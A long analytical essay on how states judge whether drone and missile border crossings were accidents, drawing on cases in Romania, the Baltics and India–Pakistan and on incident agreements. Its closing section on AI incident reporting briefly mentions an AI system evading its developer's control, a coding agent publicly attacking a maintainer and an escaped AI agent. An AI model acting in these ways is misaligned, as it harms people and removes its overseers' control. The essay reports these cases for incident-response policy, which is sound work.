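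Foresight matters directly under the law of neutrality, which protects countries that are not parties to a war. A group of experts on cyber operations agreed that unforeseeable spillover into a neutral country does not violate this law, and that foreseeable spillover requires weighing the military need against the neutral country's safety. Just Security applies the same approach to jamming and concludes that Russia probably violated Baltic neutrality, even if it didn't mean to divert the drones, because the crossings in March had made the danger clear. It calls the case close and says it would matter whether Russia could have protected its ports in another way.

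### Stopping an intruder without proving intent

A state may enforce its rules in its own airspace, by force if necessary, without first establishing that an armed attack is under way. International lawyers call this enforcement jurisdiction. It allows a state to stop a drone over its territory but not to bomb the place the drone came from.

Before Romania's Law 73 of 2025, the armed forces could act against an unauthorised drone in peacetime only if it threatened a military facility or flew in a designated training zone (Marica, 2025, *Romania enacts law allowing military to down unauthorized drones*). The new law allows them to neutralise or destroy any drone that enters without permission. Ilie Bolojan, then acting president, signed it on 19 May 2025 (Pană, 2025, *Bolojan promulgates strategic law on airspace use and security*).

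The Romanian bill would let forces take over a drone, disable its communications, or physically stop or destroy it. People chosen by the Supreme Council of National Defence could order a shoot-down (Marica, 2025, *Chamber of Deputies approves bill allowing Romania to shoot down unauthorized drones*). Forces could destroy a drone if neither Romanian nor NATO forces could control its flight, according to Radio Moldova's *Romania passes bill allowing drone destruction in airspace* (2025). An officer can check whether a drone has permission and whether anyone can control it without knowing why it came.

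On 24 July 2026 Romanian radar detected a drone about 20 kilometres east of Sulina, on the Black Sea coast. After it entered Romanian airspace, an F-16 shot it down with a missile over an unpopulated area near Padina, according to the Romanian Ministry of National Defence's *Drone Neutralized by Romanian Air Force Pilot in National Airspace*. The law did not require the pilot's commanders to decide whether Russia had sent it there on purpose.

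Some lawyers would justify such a shot as self-defence. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* argues that Poland could treat the drones of September 2025 as an act of aggression because it couldn't know whether they were armed. But Poland didn't need to claim self-defence, and a state that does may later have to prove an armed attack, as the United States failed to do in Oil Platforms. A state enforcing its airspace rules has to show only that the drone had no permission and that the state's response was reasonable.

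### One deflected drone

The drone that hit the block of flats in Galați on 29 May 2026 can serve as a test. We assume President Dan was right that Ukrainian fire deflected a Russian drone on its way to the port of Reni.

1. **Did it violate Romanian sovereignty?** Yes. The drone had no permission to enter, and it doesn't matter where Russia had aimed it.

2. **Who is responsible?** Russian forces launched the drone, so Russia is. But without the Ukrainian fire it would not have reached Galați, and the strict reasoning that makes Russia responsible for jamming near Latvia would also make Ukraine responsible here.

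3. **Does either have an excuse?** Russia did not control the Ukrainian gunners, but it chose to attack a port close to Romania despite the known risk, which defeats force majeure. Ukraine could plead necessity, because it was protecting a port from an attack it had not provoked. It would have to show that it had no other way to do so and did not seriously harm an essential interest of Romania.

4. **Was it a use of force against Romania?** The explosion injured two people and damaged a building, which is probably serious enough. If the law requires hostile intent towards Romania, the answer is no. If general intent is enough, the answer is yes, because Russia meant to use force against somebody. Buchan's test also points to yes, since Russia could foresee such a crash.

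5. **Was it an armed attack?** Probably not. Russia had not aimed at Romania, and the harm was small beside what the Court calls the gravest uses of force. A stored waypoint in Galați would remove the first objection but not the second.

6. **What could Romania do?** It could have shot the drone down, though the defence ministry said there was no opportunity. It can demand compensation from Russia. It can also take countermeasures, which are peaceful steps that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty obligation, to make Russia stop and pay. Romania in fact expelled the Russian consul in Constanța and closed the consulate. A state may do both without giving any reason, so it did not have to establish what Russia had intended.

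## How a state shows that a crossing was an accident

A state whose drone or missile has crossed a border will tell its neighbour that it was an accident, whether or not it was. Because the statement is about equally probable either way, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change anyone's mind. To be believed, an innocent state has to do something that a guilty one would be unwilling or unable to copy.

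Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in 1970. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes signals as expressions of an actor's intent that are easy to produce. Indices are hard to fake, because faking them would require too great a sacrifice or because they are too much a part of how the actor works. Ukraine's assurance that it had planned no routes through Estonia is a signal. The small share of its drones that crossed is closer to an index, because Ukraine couldn't regularly use Estonian airspace as a corridor and keep nearly all its drones out of it. Daily Baltic reported that most of the drones that entered stayed for only minutes.

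In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) divided costly signals into two types. Leaders sink costs when they accept a loss in advance, and tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word. India sank a cost in 2022 when it dismissed three officers over a missile that flew into Pakistan. Ukraine discussed something closer to tying its hands in July 2026, after one of its naval drones had exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța. *Romania in talks with Ukraine to prevent further drone-related incidents* (Dumitrescu, 2026) describes a draft protocol under which Ukraine would report any loss of control and program its drones to explode before they reached Romanian waters. Ukraine would lose little by making this promise unless another live naval drone turned up in a Romanian harbour, which would show publicly that Ukraine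 had broken it.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more types of cost. Instalment costs are fixed costs that fall due later, such as the extra fuel for every flight after a country moves its drone routes away from a border. A state pays reducible costs at once but can recover them by keeping its word. For instance, an owner could deposit money for future damage and get it back after a year without crossings. In Quek's experiments, three of the four types made a statement more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. If this carries over to crossings, a small payment for a damaged roof will not persuade anyone, but a small deposit might. However, the theory is about whether a state will do what it says, while an apology is about something that has already happened.

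Let *v* be the value to a state of being believed, and let *I* and *G* be what an innocent state and a guilty state would lose by performing an act meant to show that the crossing was an accident. The act distinguishes the two if *I* < *v* < *G*, because only the innocent state then gains by performing it. If *I* and *G* are both greater than *v*, neither state performs the act, so its absence is not evidence of guilt.

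A state's words alone can sometimes be informative too. Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat can be informative even if it takes no resources to make, because it may damage relations on other matters, which a less determined state has reason to avoid. Similar reasoning might apply to apologies. Ukraine depends on Poland, Romania and the Baltic states for help, and would lose a great deal if they caught it lying about a drone. Russia has much less goodwill there to lose, so the same denial from Moscow is less credible.

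### Nobody to answer the radio

When a crewed aircraft strays across a boundary, its crew can help show within minutes that the crossing was an accident. A fighter pilot calls the crew on the emergency frequency, flies alongside and rocks the fighter's wings to tell them to follow. A lost crew has good reason to obey, whereas a crew on a mission would have to abandon it. This exchange can fail. ICAO found, for example, that Soviet forces never tried to reach Korean Air Lines flight 007 by radio.

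A drone can't respond to an intercepting pilot unless an operator has a live link to it. Without one, a stray drone and one sent deliberately will both fly on past the fighter, so failure to respond is no evidence of intent. The intercepting state has to ask the owner instead, who may not know where the drone is, and the answer may take hours or days to come back through ministries.

### Acts that are hard to copy

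| Act | What a guilty state would lose by copying it | Why an innocent state might hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before anyone asks | Surprise, and much of what it could learn from testing the neighbour's defences | It may not know the craft is lost, or may not want to admit it |
| Handing over telemetry, the data the craft sent back | Its secret, unless it forges data that match the neighbour's radar | The data expose how the system works |
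| Joint investigation | Control over witnesses and documents that could reveal an order | Foreign officers would see its weapons and procedures |
| Compensation | Money, and the option of denying ownership | It may fear a precedent for later claims |
| Punishing those responsible | The loyalty of people who did as they were told, and perhaps their silence | The fault may lie with a system rather than a person |
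| Changing routes | The access it wanted | Longer routes cost fuel and may run past more air defences |

Compensation is the weakest evidence that a crossing was an accident, because a state that crossed on purpose to test a rival's defences can easily afford to pay for the damage. A warning is stronger evidence, but a state can prepare one in advance of a deliberate crossing, so Belarus's warning to Poland in September 2025 did little to settle the question of intent. Shared telemetry and a joint investigation are the hardest to fake, but they are also the hardest for an innocent state to offer a rival.

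Ukraine did some of these things in the Constanța case, though slowly. It told Romania that on the afternoon of 4 June 2026 it had lost contact with four naval drones about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast, according to Agerpres' *MApN* (2026). Romania's defence minister, Radu Miruță, said observers had watched one boat from six the next morning but Ukraine's notice arrived only at about ten, Костенко reported. The boat exploded at 10:28. Port staff had found it before Ukraine gave notice, according to Ernst's *Explosion of Ukrainian naval drone in Romania’s Constanța port triggers fresh tensions* (2026). Miruță nevertheless said the warning had allowed a timely evacuation, according to Dawn's *Drone explodes in Romanian port; Ukraine blames Russia* (2026).

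The warning was useful for safety, but it was weak evidence that the crossing was an accident, because by ten in the morning even an owner with something to hide would have had to say something. It would have been stronger evidence if Ukraine had sent it the evening before, when nobody in Romania yet had a reason to ask.

Ukraine's later answers were more useful as evidence. Romania asked when Ukraine had lost control of the boat, whether it knew the boat's location afterwards, and what explosives were on board. Militarnyi's *Romania Calls for Ukrainian Naval Drones to Self-Destruct Near Its Waters* (2026) quotes Miruță saying that Romania would, if necessary, check the replies against its own data. Ukraine answered 14 questions and said Russian electronic warfare was the most likely cause.

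To cover 250 kilometres between noon on 4 June and the explosion, the boat had to average at least 11 kilometres per hour, several times faster than wind and current would normally carry it. Drifting alone can't explain that speed, so the boat must have been under power for much of the way. It also ended up in the west, although Ukraine said the boats had been heading for the eastern Black Sea. Any surviving records from the boat might show whether a preset course, false satellite signals or a person took it to Romania.

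On 18 October 2026 a drone entered Lithuania from the direction of Poland and crashed in the Pasvalys district, damaging a moving car without hurting the person inside. Ukraine apologised the same day and offered to share relevant information, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). Ukraine gave up almost nothing by apologising, and the offer could require it to give up more only if Lithuania accepted and asked for data that a guilty state would want to keep to itself.

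### The missile that landed in Pakistan

At 18:43 on 9 March 2022, Pakistan's air force detected an object 104 kilometres inside India, flying at two and a half to three times the speed of sound. It flew south-west, turned north-west, crossed the border and flew 124 kilometres inside Pakistan before crashing near the town of Mian Channu. It was very likely a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022). Pakistan said it was unarmed and had damaged civilian property but injured nobody.

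India had military hotlines to Pakistan but, according to Pakistani officials, did not use them. India said nothing for two days. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and the next day India's defence ministry expressed regret and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Indian officials later cited human error instead. On 23 August the air force announced that three officers had broken standard procedures and that the government had dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022, *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*).

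The second explanation, human error, was convenient for India. In January it had agreed to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, its largest arms export contract, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that publicity about a malfunction could have hurt further sales. This is a reason to be careful about accepting India's claim that the error was human rather than technical, but it has little bearing on whether somebody ordered the launch.

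Pakistan accepted neither version. Its foreign ministry asked about the missile's type and path, its safeguards, the delay, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had handled it, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. It demanded a joint inquiry. The national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, said it was hard to believe anything the Indian government said. After the dismissals, the ministry called India's measures "totally unsatisfactory" and repeated its demand, according to Dawn's *FO rejects India's 'purported closure' of inquiry into missile accidentally fired* (2022). India never agreed to a joint inquiry.

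### What Pakistan expected of an honest accident

Ul Hassan (2024), in *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, turned such complaints into a test. Ul Hassan, a researcher at a strategic studies centre in Karachi, argued that after an unintended launch India should have:

1. informed Pakistan at once and warned civilian aircraft;
2. steered the missile away from Pakistan;
3. activated its self-destruct mechanism, if it had one;
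4. agreed to a joint inquiry.

India did none of these, and Ul Hassan concludes that it fired deliberately to gauge Pakistan's reaction.

Whether a missile changed course or destroyed itself is a poor test of intent, because it depends on the missile's equipment. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism and that nobody could have aborted the flight after launch. If so, the missile would have flown on whether or not anyone had meant to fire it, so its continued flight is not evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is 1). Kazmi, of a centre in Islamabad, suggests that the connectors on the launcher might have kept passing corrections to the missile in flight, but connectors that join a missile to a truck can't do that after launch.

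India's silence is harder to excuse. The flight lasted only about ten minutes, too short for a call to do much good, but India then had two days to make one. A state testing its neighbour might stay quiet to watch the reaction, but it would also have had time to prepare a cover story, and India soon had to replace its first explanation. That looks more like an air force that didn't yet know, or didn't want to admit, what its crew had done. The silence is modest evidence at most, and it could support either accident or intent.

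Refusing a joint inquiry is also weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because innocent states have secrets too. Suppose that 30% of innocent nuclear-armed states would let a rival examine a missile and its firing procedures, and 3% of guilty ones would. Innocent states would be ten times as likely as guilty ones to agree. But 97% of guilty states and 70% of innocent ones would refuse, so guilty states would be only 1.4 times as likely to refuse. A refusal would therefore raise a 20% probability of intent to 26%.

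Ul Hassan's better argument is that the missile turned about 90 degrees into Pakistan, which implies a programmed route. But Indian defence sources said the missile had followed the path it would take in a war, and someone had apparently loaded coordinates for an inspection or exercise. A stored route across a border usually suggests a planned crossing, though for a missile kept ready for war it may show only that planners had prepared a route for wartime use.

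Some of the best evidence that the launch was an accident comes from a court case that wasn't meant to persuade Pakistan. One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, took the air force to the Delhi High Court. The air force told the court that the crew had left the missiles connected to the launcher's junction box before a road move, and that the officers knew this and failed to prevent the launch. According to Kazmi, Sharma said he had been in no position to stop it, and blamed others for overriding safety messages and a bright red warning. If somebody had ordered the launch, saying so would have been an obvious defence, though an officer might still have kept such an order secret. In Kazmi's and Ul Hassan's accounts, the two sides argued about who had been careless, and neither claimed that anyone had intended the launch.

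Kazmi also thinks the launch was probably deliberate, because elaborate safeguards should have made an accident almost impossible. Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who once ran Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, said the launch could not have happened without political clearance. Both assume that the safeguards worked and the crew used them, which the court papers dispute. Kazmi's objection to the word "accidental" is stronger, because if officers knew that the missiles were connected and overrode the warnings, the launch was closer to reckless.

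### Why the crisis stayed contained

Pakistan could decide against retaliating without believing India's explanation, but it had to judge whether more missiles were coming. A war was very unlikely to start with a single unarmed missile that landed far from any important target, and the two countries were in a fairly calm period. Pakistani officials had also guessed, probably wrongly, that the missile was headed for an Indian firing range before it turned, which made a failed test easy to imagine.

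Whether Pakistan should strike back also depended on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If a war between nuclear powers would be 99 times as bad as letting a deliberate shot pass, Pakistan would have had to be more than 99% sure of intent before striking back. It reportedly suspended flights for nearly six hours and kept frontline bases on alert until 14 March, steps that made sense whether or not the launch was deliberate. Pakistan's foreign ministry later presented the country's "exemplary restraint" as proof that it was a responsible nuclear state, so holding back also had a diplomatic benefit.

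The Federation of American Scientists thinks luck played a large part. Two days of silence could have been disastrous if the missile had killed people, or if it had arrived during the crisis of February 2019, when the two countries' air forces bombed each other's territory. India also disputed Pakistan's map of the flight. It said the launch site was near Ambala, about 175 kilometres from where Pakistan first detected the missile, so Pakistan may have been making decisions based on a partly wrong flight path.

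### When the victim chooses the word

The political scientist Yarhi-Milo argues that observers' biases and the interests of their organisations influence which indicators they find credible, so leaders and intelligence services may disagree about the same rival. Telemetry might therefore convince an analyst but not a president.

The receiving state also sends signals. For years Romania declined to treat Russian drones that crossed the Danube as deliberate attacks. The German Marshall Fund's *A Wake-Up Call on the Danube* (2026) describes this as a calculated choice. By calling the crossings spillover, Romania avoided having to respond as if to an attack and denied Moscow a pretext to call NATO a party to the war. Romanian F-16s tracked the drones but didn't shoot them down. In September 2025 the pilots had permission to fire but held back because of the danger from debris.

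The policy had drawbacks. If a government calls every crossing spillover, outsiders can't tell what it believes about a particular one, and the sender may conclude that further crossings are safe. The label also became hard to maintain after a drone injured people in their home in Galați in May 2026.

Romania and its partners then condemned Russia without saying whether it had aimed at Galați. The foreign ministry called the incident a "serious and irresponsible escalation", according to European Pravda's *Romania on Russian drone crashing into residential building* (2026), and the EEAS's *EU Statement on the reckless violation of the EU’s airspace by Russia* (2026) called it a "reckless act". President Nicușor Dan said that when Russia strikes cities across the Danube, it has to make sure it doesn't hurt Romanians. His complaint was about Russia's lack of care, so it holds even if Ukrainian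 fire deflected the drone. Dan also said that Romania might expel the Russian ambassador if such incidents continued, according to Ernst's *Rising tensions between Bucharest and Moscow after Russian drone incident in Galați*. Saying this in public made it somewhat harder for Romania to ignore another incident.

In July, Romania shot down two drones within 24 hours. Sandu-Valentin Mateiu, a retired naval officer, found it hard to believe that the incidents happened by chance, according to Pricop's *Cum vede un expert militar doborârea pe teritoriul României a două drone* (2026).

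The German Marshall Fund argued that an attack requires a response in a way that a stray drone does not. Later remarks by Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, suggest that a government has more choice than this. Mediafax's *Nicușor Dan avertizează că Rusia încearcă să extindă războiul din Ucraina* (2026) reported that Dan said in October strikes on commercial ships in the Black Sea could not be considered accidental. But when asked about invoking Article 5, NATO's mutual-defence clause, he insisted that Romania did not want to escalate.

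## Agreements made before an incident

Romania and Ukraine discussed a protocol on stray naval drones in July 2026, after a drone boat had exploded at Constanța in June. If Ukraine had promised before the explosion to report any loss of control within an hour, Romanian officials could have treated a late report as a warning sign. Without such a promise, they had no standard for how quickly an innocent owner should report a loss of control.

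In an incident agreement, states decide in advance how their forces will behave and communicate when they meet or stray. This makes intent easier to judge because it changes what harmless crews do. Suppose that 30% of pilots on harmless flights pass within a kilometre of a foreign warship, and 60% of pilots who want to threaten it do. A hostile pilot is then only twice as likely as a harmless one to pass that close. Now suppose both navies agree to stay a kilometre away. If 2% of harmless pilots still come closer by mistake, and 40% of hostile ones by choice, a hostile pilot becomes 20 times as likely as a harmless one to make a close pass. If the prior odds of hostility are 1 to 20, the probability that a pilot who passes that close is hostile is 9% without the rule and 50% with it. Keeping away is much weaker evidence of harmless intent, since 98% of harmless pilots and 60% of hostile ones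 do so.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, Soviet and American crews flew low over each other's ships, bumped them on purpose and staged mock attacks. Pedrozo (2012) describes how a Soviet ship collided with the American destroyer Walker, which was trying to keep Soviet vessels away from an aircraft carrier in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the two navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. A summary by the Federation of American Scientists lists its main duties:

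- Ships avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and don't manoeuvre in heavy traffic.
- Surveillance ships keep far enough away not to embarrass or endanger the ships they are watching.
- Crews don't simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges.
- Ships use standard signals and give warning when submarines are exercising nearby.
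- Aircraft commanders use the greatest caution in approaching the other side's aircraft and ships.

The two sides also report incidents through their naval attachés and review them at yearly meetings, which they were still holding in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

The agreement sets no fixed distance like the kilometre in the example. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the Americans insisted on general rules of conduct. Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, argued in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute that fixed distances would reduce ambiguity about intent, because American captains must defend their ships against "demonstrated hostile intent" and can't easily tell when a fast, low pass shows it. But a pilot could then harass a ship all day from just outside the limit without breaking a rule.

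Even general rules let a government count breaches. In spring 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American ship Harlan County went to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States alleged six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). Six breaches in eight days can hardly all have been careless mistakes by crews, but they don't show whether Moscow or a local commander wanted the ship gone.

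Pedrozo credits the agreement with nearly eliminating unsafe behaviour over forty years, while other analysts see a smaller effect. The Soviet bumping of two American warships in 1988 is a common counterexample, but it is weakened by the location. The Soviet Union claimed those waters as its own, and the agreement applies only outside territorial seas.

Uncrewed craft fall outside the agreement. It defines aircraft as "military manned" craft, and a warship as one with a crew under naval discipline.

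### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9, a large remotely piloted surveillance drone, over the Black Sea. The drone was in international airspace, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). Defense One (2023) reported that the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one of them hit its propeller, forcing the Americans to bring it down in the sea. Russia said its pilots had neither fired at the drone nor touched it, and that it had crashed after manoeuvring abruptly. But video from the drone, which the American military released two days later, shows a fighter spraying fuel and then, after a break in the picture, a bent propeller blade.

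Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that dumping fuel and flying in front of the MQ-9 would have violated the 1972 agreement if the aircraft had had a crew. Seapower reported that when a Su-27 made two close passes at a crewed American EP-3 surveillance plane, the United States cited the agreement by name in its statement. After the attack on the MQ-9, the United States could call the intercept unsafe and unprofessional, but could not say that Russia had broken a rule it had agreed to.

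According to JURIST's *US claims military drone downed by Russian fighter over Black Sea* (2023), Russia's defence ministry said the drone had violated a temporary airspace zone that Russia itself had declared for its war in Ukraine and announced to all airspace users. But entering a zone is evidence of hostility only if harmless operators stay out of it. The United States didn't accept Russia's zone, so its drones would have flown there even on routine patrols.

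CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) argues that an agreement covering drones probably would not have prevented the collision between the Russian fighter and the drone, because a state can choose to break such a rule. The rule would have been more useful afterwards. Spraying fuel over the drone could not have been an accident, so the harassment was deliberate. The collision may have been only reckless, because it endangered the fighter too. General Mark Milley said that Russian behaviour had recently become somewhat more aggressive and that analysts had not yet worked out why. An agreed list of breaches, covering both drones and crewed aircraft, would have made that trend easier to measure.

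### Straying into the other side's territory

The 1972 agreement deals with encounters at sea. A later one, the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), covers crossings directly. The top Soviet and American military officers signed it in June 1989. It applies in peacetime when one side's forces enter the other's territory because of force majeure or "unintentional actions", and sets out what both sides must do:

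1. Intruders who know that force majeure has carried them across, or may do so, keep trying to contact the other side. The agreement lists radio frequencies, standard phrases and visual signals.
2. If the intruders have strayed by mistake, the host's forces try to contact them, warn them and find out the reasons for their actions.
3. The intruders take account of the host's instructions, and either leave or go to a place the host chooses.
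4. At that place, the host lets them contact their own diplomats, takes care of them, protects their equipment and helps them repair it and leave.

The host must follow the procedure even if nobody has told it how the crossing happened. It can therefore respond peacefully first and judge intent from what the intruders do. To comply, a crew on a spying mission would have to hand itself and its equipment to the host, so compliance is better evidence of an accident than an excuse alone.

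The agreement covers only the armed forces. Officials said it was not aimed at cases like the Korean airliner of 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*.

The agreement's definition of "aircraft" covers military drones, since it includes any military aircraft and doesn't mention a crew. But the clause on crossings covers "personnel and equipment" that enter together because of unintentional actions by "such personnel", and no personnel enter with a drone. A lawyer reading the clause generously might count the remote operator, since the agreement defines a commander as the individual with authority to command an aircraft. That reading could work for a drone with a live link to its operator, but not for one following a stored route.

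The 1989 agreement also has a procedure for jamming. Forces that detect interference with their "command and control networks" may tell the other side, which must stop the interference if it finds that it is causing it. This clearly covers a drone's control link, but it is less clear whether it covers satellite navigation. A similar rule around the Gulf of Finland would at least have produced dated complaints and replies, although Russia would have been very unlikely to switch off the jammers protecting its oil ports. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* lists ten NATO members besides the United States that have agreements with Russia on incidents on the high seas. It lists only Canada and Greece as also having agreements like the 1989 one. Poland, Romania and the Baltic states are not among the ten.

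### India and Pakistan

In April 1991, India and Pakistan signed an agreement on preventing airspace violations. It bars combat aircraft, including reconnaissance aircraft, from flying within ten kilometres of the other country's airspace, with exceptions for certain airfields. Unarmed transport aircraft may come within one kilometre. If an inadvertent violation happens, the country responsible must investigate promptly and inform the other air force's headquarters of the results "without delay", through diplomatic channels.

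The ten-kilometre limit gives the other side time and evidence. A fighter that drifts off course enters the forbidden strip before it reaches the border, and at 900 kilometres per hour it takes 40 seconds to cross the strip. A drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour takes more than three minutes, which is long enough for a phone call if someone is ready to make it.

The agreement doesn't mention uncrewed craft, but the duty to investigate doesn't depend on a crew. Because the agreement refers to violations of airspace, it could even cover a missile such as the BrahMos of 2022. India took more than five months to announce its findings on that incident. The agreement leaves the inquiry to the country that caused the violation, so Pakistan's demand for a joint investigation went beyond what India had promised in 1991.

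### Rules for autonomous craft

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in their 2021 report for CNAS. They wanted to reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer how far humans intended a machine's actions. They modeled the proposal partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and on maritime prize law, which for centuries regulated how warships and privateers could treat other ships in wartime. The captains of warships and privateers were out of contact with their governments for weeks, much like a drone without a radio link.

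The agreement would set rules of the road for autonomous craft, mainly in the air and at sea. States could also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, if every navy's autonomous ships fire back when attacked but never fire first, nobody gains by shooting at one. They also describe how prize law failed in the First World War, when navies abandoned it because submarines could follow it only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack.

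A comparable rule for borders might require any drone that loses its control link to circle in place. An honest operator would lose some flying time, but an operator who wanted pictures from across the border would have to give them up to look innocent. Drones that normally fly without a link would need a different trigger, such as the loss of satellite reception.

CNAS's 2024 proposals apply similar ideas to the United States and China. The two countries' 2014 understanding on encounters at sea and in the air appears to exclude uncrewed warships, Shugart writes, and doesn't tell crews to avoid blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. CNAS recommends three steps:

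1. The United States declares, together with allies, that it will apply existing rules to uncrewed craft.
2. Washington and Beijing make small amendments to the agreements they already have.
3. They negotiate fuller rules, including radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, a ban on blinding their sensors and a ban on arming them with nuclear weapons.

Shugart adds a way to announce that a craft is no longer under control, and areas where uncrewed craft would have to be unarmed.

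CNAS would base the rules on things the other side can check, such as a drone's position, movements, markings and broadcasts. It doesn't expect outsiders to be able to tell whether software or a remote pilot is flying the drone. This is a problem for another of Horowitz and Scharre's ideas, marking autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals. They accept that such markings would be believable only if states had strong reasons to use them honestly. A signal that a drone is out of control has the same weakness, because a guilty operator can send it too. It would be more convincing if the drone also had to start circling. A spoofed drone might not send the signal, because its software would calculate that it was on the correct route.

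### What happens in a crisis

CNAS tested its options in a tabletop exercise about a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China. Shugart concludes from such exercises that the measures may fail in a full-blown crisis, because both sides might want to use drones to apply pressure without risking lives. Lin-Greenberg's wargames give this some support, since players reacted more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew. Dropping the rules might therefore help leaders avoid war, but it would also make a drone's behaviour harder to interpret just when a mistake would be most dangerous.

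The proposals allow either side to exempt its uncrewed craft from all the rules except the nuclear ban, for as long as it needs. An exemption loosens the rules, but if a state announces one, its rival at least knows that close approaches are no longer evidence of an attack. If the state starts breaking the rules without an announcement, its rival has to guess whether it is following different rules or has different intentions.

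Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also expects an autonomous incidents agreement to work best in peacetime. The article is mostly about nuclear weapons, and it mainly argues that the danger from military AI changes as people gain experience with it. At first they trust a system too much and overlook its errors. After some disappointments they may trust it too little and ignore correct information that could have exposed a false alarm. Eventually their expectations match its performance. States that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack have less reason to take risks with AI in the meantime.

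This suggests that incident agreements are most needed early, when overconfident militaries deploy systems that still fail often. Horowitz also argues that it is hard to show a software failure was an accident. A government can display a burnt-out engine, but a faulty line of code might look like an invented excuse, and showing the rest of the program would reveal how the weapon works. An agreement could give states a reason to report accidents before anyone accuses them. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

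### Reporting AI incidents across borders

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Little is publicly known about the channel, including who staffs it, what counts as an incident and whether anyone has used it. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

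Officials who run such a channel have to decide which incidents to report. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, propose eight criteria for this, arranged as a flowchart. An official first checks whether AI contributed to the incident and whether the incident is in scope. Some events then trigger immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt yet:

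- An AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Somebody steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a model that could greatly help people cause harm.
- An AI system evades the control of its developer.

For other incidents, the official assesses how severe the harm is, alone or together with related incidents. If it is below the threshold, the remaining questions are whether it could spread across borders, whether it could become irreversible, and whether the event was a near miss. The result is escalation to an international response, an alert that shares information or offers help, or no action. Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents:

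| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-linked hackers used an AI coding agent for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated articles | Escalate |
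| A network of over 280 websites fed Russian disinformation into AI training data | Escalate |
| The AI agent platform Moltbook exposed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed | No action |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | No action |
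| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | No action |

The framework itself does not exclude military systems, but it defers to existing laws, which often exempt them. The Israeli case falls outside the framework for this reason. A military drone whose AI led it across a border probably would too, and would need an agreement like the one Horowitz and Scharre propose.

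Gomez and colleagues also considered intent as a criterion and rejected it, because officials can rarely establish it during a first assessment and don't need it to decide whether to call for help. They note that international health rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. Agreed criteria that left out intent would have helped the players in RAND's exercise on the Los Angeles cyberattack, who didn't know whether China or an escaped AI agent was responsible. They could have contacted Beijing without accusing it or clearing it.

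The criteria can be applied only if somebody reports the incident. AI developers usually see the first signs and have the least incentive to report them, so Gomez and colleagues favour mandatory reporting.

### Excuses, secrets and unanswered calls

A state could exploit rules for accidental crossings to test its neighbour. It could send a drone over the border, report a loss of control as the agreement requires, and demand the lenient treatment given to accidents. Rules can limit this if they make the excuse less useful, as the 1989 procedure does by expecting intruders to leave or land where the host tells them. A similar rule for drones might let the host keep the wreck and read its memory. Requiring states to report every loss of control also creates a record. If a state reports ten failures in a year and all ten drones passed over radar stations, the reports are evidence that the crossings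 were deliberate.

No rule will stop a government that is willing to break it openly. India and China had several agreements to reduce tension along their border, but their troops still fought deadly clashes there from 2020. CNAS suggests the agreements' limits on weapons may have kept the death toll down, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.

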